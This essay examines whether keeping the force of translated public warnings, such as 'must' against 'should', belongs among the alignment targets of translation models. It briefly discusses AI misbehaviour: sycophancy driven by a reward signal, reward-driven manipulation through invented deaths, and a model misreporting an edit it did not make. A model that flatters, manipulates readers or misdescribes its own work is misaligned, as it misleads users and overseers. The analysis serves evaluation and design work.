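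TechYes reported that OpenAI's 2025 rules let a model translate sensitive material that it wouldn't produce itself, such as a sentence about drugs. This suggests that a model shouldn't tone down an alarming warning merely because it would be reluctant to write one. *AI for everyone in every language* (Manyika, 2026) describes Google's ambition for models to understand languages "exactly as they are expressed", which concerns understanding more than the wording of a translation.

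Askell and Carlsmith come closest to a rule against softening when they say they don't want Claude to deliver a watered-down version of a task without telling the user. They mean a model that deliberately does less than it could. A model that turns "must" into "should" has usually just chosen its words poorly, so the rule applies only by analogy.

### Why force might belong among the targets

When a utility asks for a Vietnamese translation of a mandatory notice, it wants the translation to be an order too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things a model could be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. A fluent translation that tells residents what they "should" do arguably follows the instruction "Translate this notice", but it doesn't do what the utility intended.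 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says more generally that models need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". They also ask it to respect standards that people hold but wouldn't think to mention, such as not switching to another programming language halfway through a job. Translating orders as orders could be one of these standards, since few utilities would think to ask for it when requesting a translation of a warning.

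This failure is also unusually hard to notice. When a model writes faulty code, the program often crashes and the user complains. But when a Vietnamese translation turns a utility's order into advice, utility staff who don't read Vietnamese and residents who don't read English can't see the change. Developers can't rely on complaints to correct the problem, so they have good reason to test for it.

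Another argument is that a softened translation misreports the sender. A translator who writes "The water is safe" isn't personally vouching for the water, but is implicitly claiming that the utility told people this. Honesty rules seem not to apply to the statement about the water, because it isn't the translator's own claim. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions", and Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate as an example. Honesty rules do apply to the implicit claim, which is false if the utility wrote "must" and the translation has "should", whether or not the water is safe.

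Changing how polite a speaker sounds in translation can misrepresent them. In an experiment published in 1988, the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson had mock jurors listen to a Spanish-speaking witness through an interpreter. Some heard an English version that kept the witness's polite forms, and others heard one without them. Those who heard the polite version found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. The experiment concerned human interpreting in court, where people are judging the speaker, so the effect may be weaker for a notice from a utility.

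Finally, people should get equally serious warnings whatever language they speak. Briefs alone may not achieve this, because Merx and colleagues found that they help some languages more than others. In their test on more than 50 languages, a brief raised suitability scores by 20 to 28 points in Arabic and Japanese, by 13 to 16 in French, Italian and Dutch, and by little in Gujarati and Zulu. A model judge preferred Gemma-3-27B's briefed translations to its unbriefed ones in 72% of French cases and 57% of Khmer ones. With the newer Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 64% and 67%, so the gap between those two languages may be closing. These scores measure register, and nobody has made the same comparison for force.

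### Why it might not

Critics can reply that a weakened order is simply a bad translation. OpenAI's 2025 rules separated misaligned goals, where a model pursues the wrong objective, from execution errors, where it understands the task but gets something wrong. OpenAI's example of the latter was an incorrect medication dose. Weakening "must" to "should" looks much more like an execution error than a misaligned goal. The 2026 version puts all failures that originate with the model in one group, and Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep the distinction.

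The distinction matters because better training data should reduce execution errors, while a model with the wrong objective might get better at pursuing it. So far, improvement in register fits the first pattern, since larger Gemma models suited their readers better even without a brief. A brief still raised the scores of the three largest by about 10 points on average. It gave the models information they had lacked, which a human translator would also have needed, though someone who favours treating register as an alignment target could take the gain as a sign of a fault in the models' default behaviour.

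Calling the force of a warning an alignment target would mainly change who tests for it and what the developer promises. That could be worth doing even if translations get the force wrong through ordinary error.

A more serious objection is that nobody agrees what the right register is. A health department may want to sound official, its readers may prefer a friendly leaflet, and elders in the community may think the friendly version disrespectful. Research on pluralistic alignment, which asks how to align models with people who hold different values, offers some help. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement:

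| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Applied to a translated notice |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | presents the range of reasonable answers | offers the utility several versions to choose from |
| Steerable | adopts a particular perspective on request | uses the form of address the utility names |
| Distributional | gives answers in the same proportions as a population would | says *usted* in 60% of notices and *tú* in 40%, if that is how speakers split |

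The last would be absurd for an authority, which needs to sound like the same institution every week. Offering several versions would help a utility preparing a template but confuse a resident during a tornado. Steering therefore fits best, and it answers the objection for register, because the developer only has to train the model to follow the agency's choice, not decide whether Colombians prefer *usted*. Agencies can also steer force, but force has a sensible default, since very few agencies would want an order translated as a suggestion.

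Rewarding urgency could make translation models alarmist. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' rules, notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery. OpenAI partly blamed an extra reward signal based on user feedback. Translated warnings could become exaggerated in a similar way if raters gave higher marks to versions that sounded urgent.

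A developer could instead penalise any difference between the original and the translation. But it would probably want to penalise weakening more, and that also causes trouble. Let *s* be the force of the original on a five-point scale and *t* the force of the translation:

penalty = 3 × (s − t) if the translation is too weak, and 1 × (t − s) if it is too strong

A system does best by matching *s* when *s* is known, but when *s* is uncertain it does best by choosing a *t* with an estimated 75% chance of being at or above *s*, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the system should overshoot its best estimate by about half a point. It would do this for every sentence where *s* was uncertain, including plain information. Stating the force of each sentence in the brief would reduce the uncertainty and therefore the exaggeration.

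Aiming for an equal effect on readers could also justify manipulation. Suppose 90% of English readers boil their water after reading the notice, but only 70% of readers in another community do, because they distrust the utility. A system rewarded for closing that gap might invent deaths or falsely imply that a religious leader supports the order. Nida wouldn't have accepted this, because he also required a translation to reflect the meaning and intent of the source, but a reward based only on readers' behaviour would omit that requirement. OpenAI's red lines, which take priority over its other rules, prohibit using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

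This objection defeats equal effect as a training goal. It doesn't touch a target that compares what the two texts tell people to do.

### What human translators promise

Professional codes of ethics addressed these questions before AI companies did, and they differ more on register than on force. The code of NAJIT, the US association of court interpreters and translators, requires members to conserve the register, style and tone of the source language, convey hedges and false starts, and retain culturally bound terms that have no direct English equivalent. A court has to judge the witness, so an interpreter who tidied up a rude answer would be interfering with the evidence.

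Health interpreters have more freedom to adjust tone. In its 2004 code, the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care asks them to convey the content and spirit of a message and to take its cultural context into account. An interpreter could therefore phrase a doctor's brusque question more politely if it would sound normal in English but insulting in the patient's language.

The 2012 code of AUSIT, the Australian institute of interpreters and translators, gives the most useful account of a translator's responsibility for public warnings. It defines accuracy as preserving the content and intent of a message. Under the code, practitioners "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed", and they are responsible for transferring a message but not for what the parties choose to communicate.

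The translation scholar Christiane Nord reached a similar position starting from Vermeer's theory. In the late 1980s she added a duty of loyalty to the author and the readers as well as to the client. A translator may depart from the original to serve a new purpose, but not without the knowledge of people who rely on the translation to represent it.

Developers can't simply copy translators' professional codes into a model's rules. The codes bind people whom a client can question and an association can discipline. They also rely on translators knowing when they are changing something, but a model may not detect its own changes.

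### Three difficult messages

The approaches translators have debated give different answers when the original is awkward or wrong. In the table, "copying the tone" means keeping the original's surface style, "recreating the effect" is Nida's aim, and "serving the purpose" is Vermeer's. Both Japanese phrases mean "do not drink the tap water". The first is a curt command, and the second uses the polite form usual in official notices.

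| | A blunt order | An understated danger | A false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Do not drink the tap water." | "Residents may wish to boil tap water." | "Anyone worried about lead can relax." |
| Copying the tone | 水道水を飲むな (*suidōsui o nomu na*) | "may wish to" | "can relax" |
| Recreating the effect | 水道水を飲まないでください (*suidōsui o nomanaide kudasai*) | wording that worries readers as little as the English does | wording that calms readers as well as the English does |
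| Serving the purpose | the polite form, or the command if people must react in seconds | "must boil", if the purpose is to prevent illness | depends on whose purpose counts |

#### The blunt order

The English sentence is direct but not rude, because English speakers expect official prohibitions to sound like that. *Nomu na* is just as blunt, but many Japanese readers would take it as a scolding. *Nomanaide kudasai* has the same ending as official tsunami instructions, so most readers should still understand it as a prohibition. House's method would also lead to the polite form, since a Japanese utility would use it.

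Recreating the original's effect works well here because the two languages use different grammar for the same purpose. Copying its tone is right only when readers need to know how the speaker sounded, for example when a court is deciding whether an official insulted somebody.

#### The understated danger

Suppose the utility gives a model the notice and a laboratory report showing *E. coli* in the supply. The notice's "may wish to" is much too weak. A model that served the utility's purpose could infer that the utility wants to prevent illness and use the Spanish for "must" instead.

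But Spanish speakers would then receive an order the utility never gave, while English speakers kept the weak version and went on drinking the water. The utility wouldn't know that its two notices differed. OpenAI addresses this temptation in general terms in its new rules. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", though it also criticises models that follow instructions only literally. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide.

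Askell and Carlsmith give a similar answer for software. A model asked to fix one bug should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. By the same rule, a translation model would translate "may wish to" as it stands and tell the utility, "The laboratory report shows *E. coli*, but this notice makes boiling optional. Do you want to change both versions?" The health interpreters' code also allows an interpreter to speak up as an advocate when a patient's health is at risk and less intrusive steps have failed.

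Mild wording isn't always a mistake. When a British council says it "would advise" residents to leave, local people may understand this as a firm instruction. A translator who copies the mildness into a language without that convention weakens the message. Recreating the effect works best here, but the translator has to know the convention. A model with neither a laboratory report nor information about how British officials phrase instructions can't distinguish an understated order from real advice, so it should ask which is meant.

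#### The false reassurance

In July 2015 a spokesman for Michigan's environmental regulator said on the radio that anyone worried about lead in Flint's drinking water could relax. An EPA employee had already warned in an internal memo that lead levels in the city were high, and the state acknowledged the problem that autumn.

The aim of recreating the original's effect works worst here, because a translation that did it better would mislead more people. But a Spanish version that replaced "can relax" with "should be careful" would misreport what the spokesman said. Residents who read it wouldn't learn that the state had told everyone not to worry, and couldn't hold it to account later. A faithful translation protects them from this only if they also learn that the claim is doubtful.

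The model's next step should depend on who is using it. If the regulator asks for the translation and the memo is among its files, the model should point out the contradiction. If the regulator insists, the model could refuse, provided it does so openly, which Askell and Carlsmith call being a "transparent conscientious objector". If a resident asks, the model should translate the sentence and add, outside the translation, that there is evidence against the claim. OpenAI has promised users of its consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe new guidance on handling false or unsupported premises.

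Without the memo, a model in July 2015 would probably have had no good reason to doubt the regulator. A model can also wrongly attach a warning to a true statement about a vaccine. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company didn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality very broadly. Keeping the comment separate from the translation limits the damage if the model is mistaken, because readers can still see what the official said.

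### A narrower target

A developer could leave most decisions about register to the agency and adopt a narrower rule. The model would never silently change a message's obligation, certainty or urgency, and it would flag any word that affects these and has no equivalent in the target language. No developer has published this rule for translation, but it is close to AUSIT's ban on softening or strengthening and to NAJIT's treatment of untranslatable terms.

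OpenAI's levels of authority show how the rule could work alongside preferences about style. Context alone can override a "guideline", so someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default. Formality could be a guideline, so that a model would choose *usted* or *tú* from the situation. Force could be a user-level default. A health department could then ask for "a softer version that only recommends the vaccine", but a model wouldn't be allowed to change "must" to "could" just because a leaflet was friendly.

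The rule would require few flags for an ordinary notice. A good translator could settle almost all the choices in the Spanish boil-water notice without help, and would need to ask the utility only about "by Thursday".

Signal words need flags more often. A model translating the Japanese evacuation term *hinan shiji* could add the note, "This is the strongest evacuation message Japan normally issues, but 'order' may wrongly suggest a legal penalty." The note should go to whoever asked for the translation, whether that is the agency or a resident. A phone alert has no room for a note, and if a system publishes directly, nobody may see it in time, which is another reason to settle signal words before an emergency. The system could send other flags to the official on duty while the alert goes out.

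Too many flags would make the rule useless, because an official who gets forty on each notice will stop reading them. Askell and Carlsmith count unnecessary caveats and clarifying questions among the ways a model can fail people. A reasonable threshold is to flag a difference only if it could change what a resident does.

The word "silently" causes a harder problem. If the rule covers only changes the model detects, it misses most accidental weakening, but if it covers every change, it becomes an ordinary standard of translation quality, as the critics say. A developer probably needs both to train the model to disclose the changes it detects and to measure separately how often the model turns orders into advice without flagging the change.

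Testers also have to check whether the model's disclosures are accurate. When GPT-4o revised the Spanish earthquake leaflet, it reported replacing a word that it had left in place. A model that learned to add "force preserved" to every translation would be worse than one that added nothing, because the official might skip the human check. Testers can catch this by planting weakened orders in drafts and counting how many the model flags.

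The narrower target deliberately excludes some harms. A notice that addresses a whole city as if it were a child could pass, as long as it still ordered people to boil their water. So could one that removed the kind of politeness that made Berk-Seligson's witness more convincing. Agencies care about these aspects of tone and can specify them in a brief. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since a Japanese verb ending can change both the politeness of an order and how urgent it sounds.

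The rule could do more than a general target for register to give speakers of every language equally serious warnings, because a developer can test it in each language. A model that weakened 1% of orders in each of 29 languages and 40% in Somali would average only 2.3%. Reporting the worst language as well as the average would reveal the problem in Somali. Until the model improves, it should warn a utility that requests a Somali translation that the translation may weaken orders. Such a warning would be a sensible use of the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which OpenAI's rules have included since August 2026.
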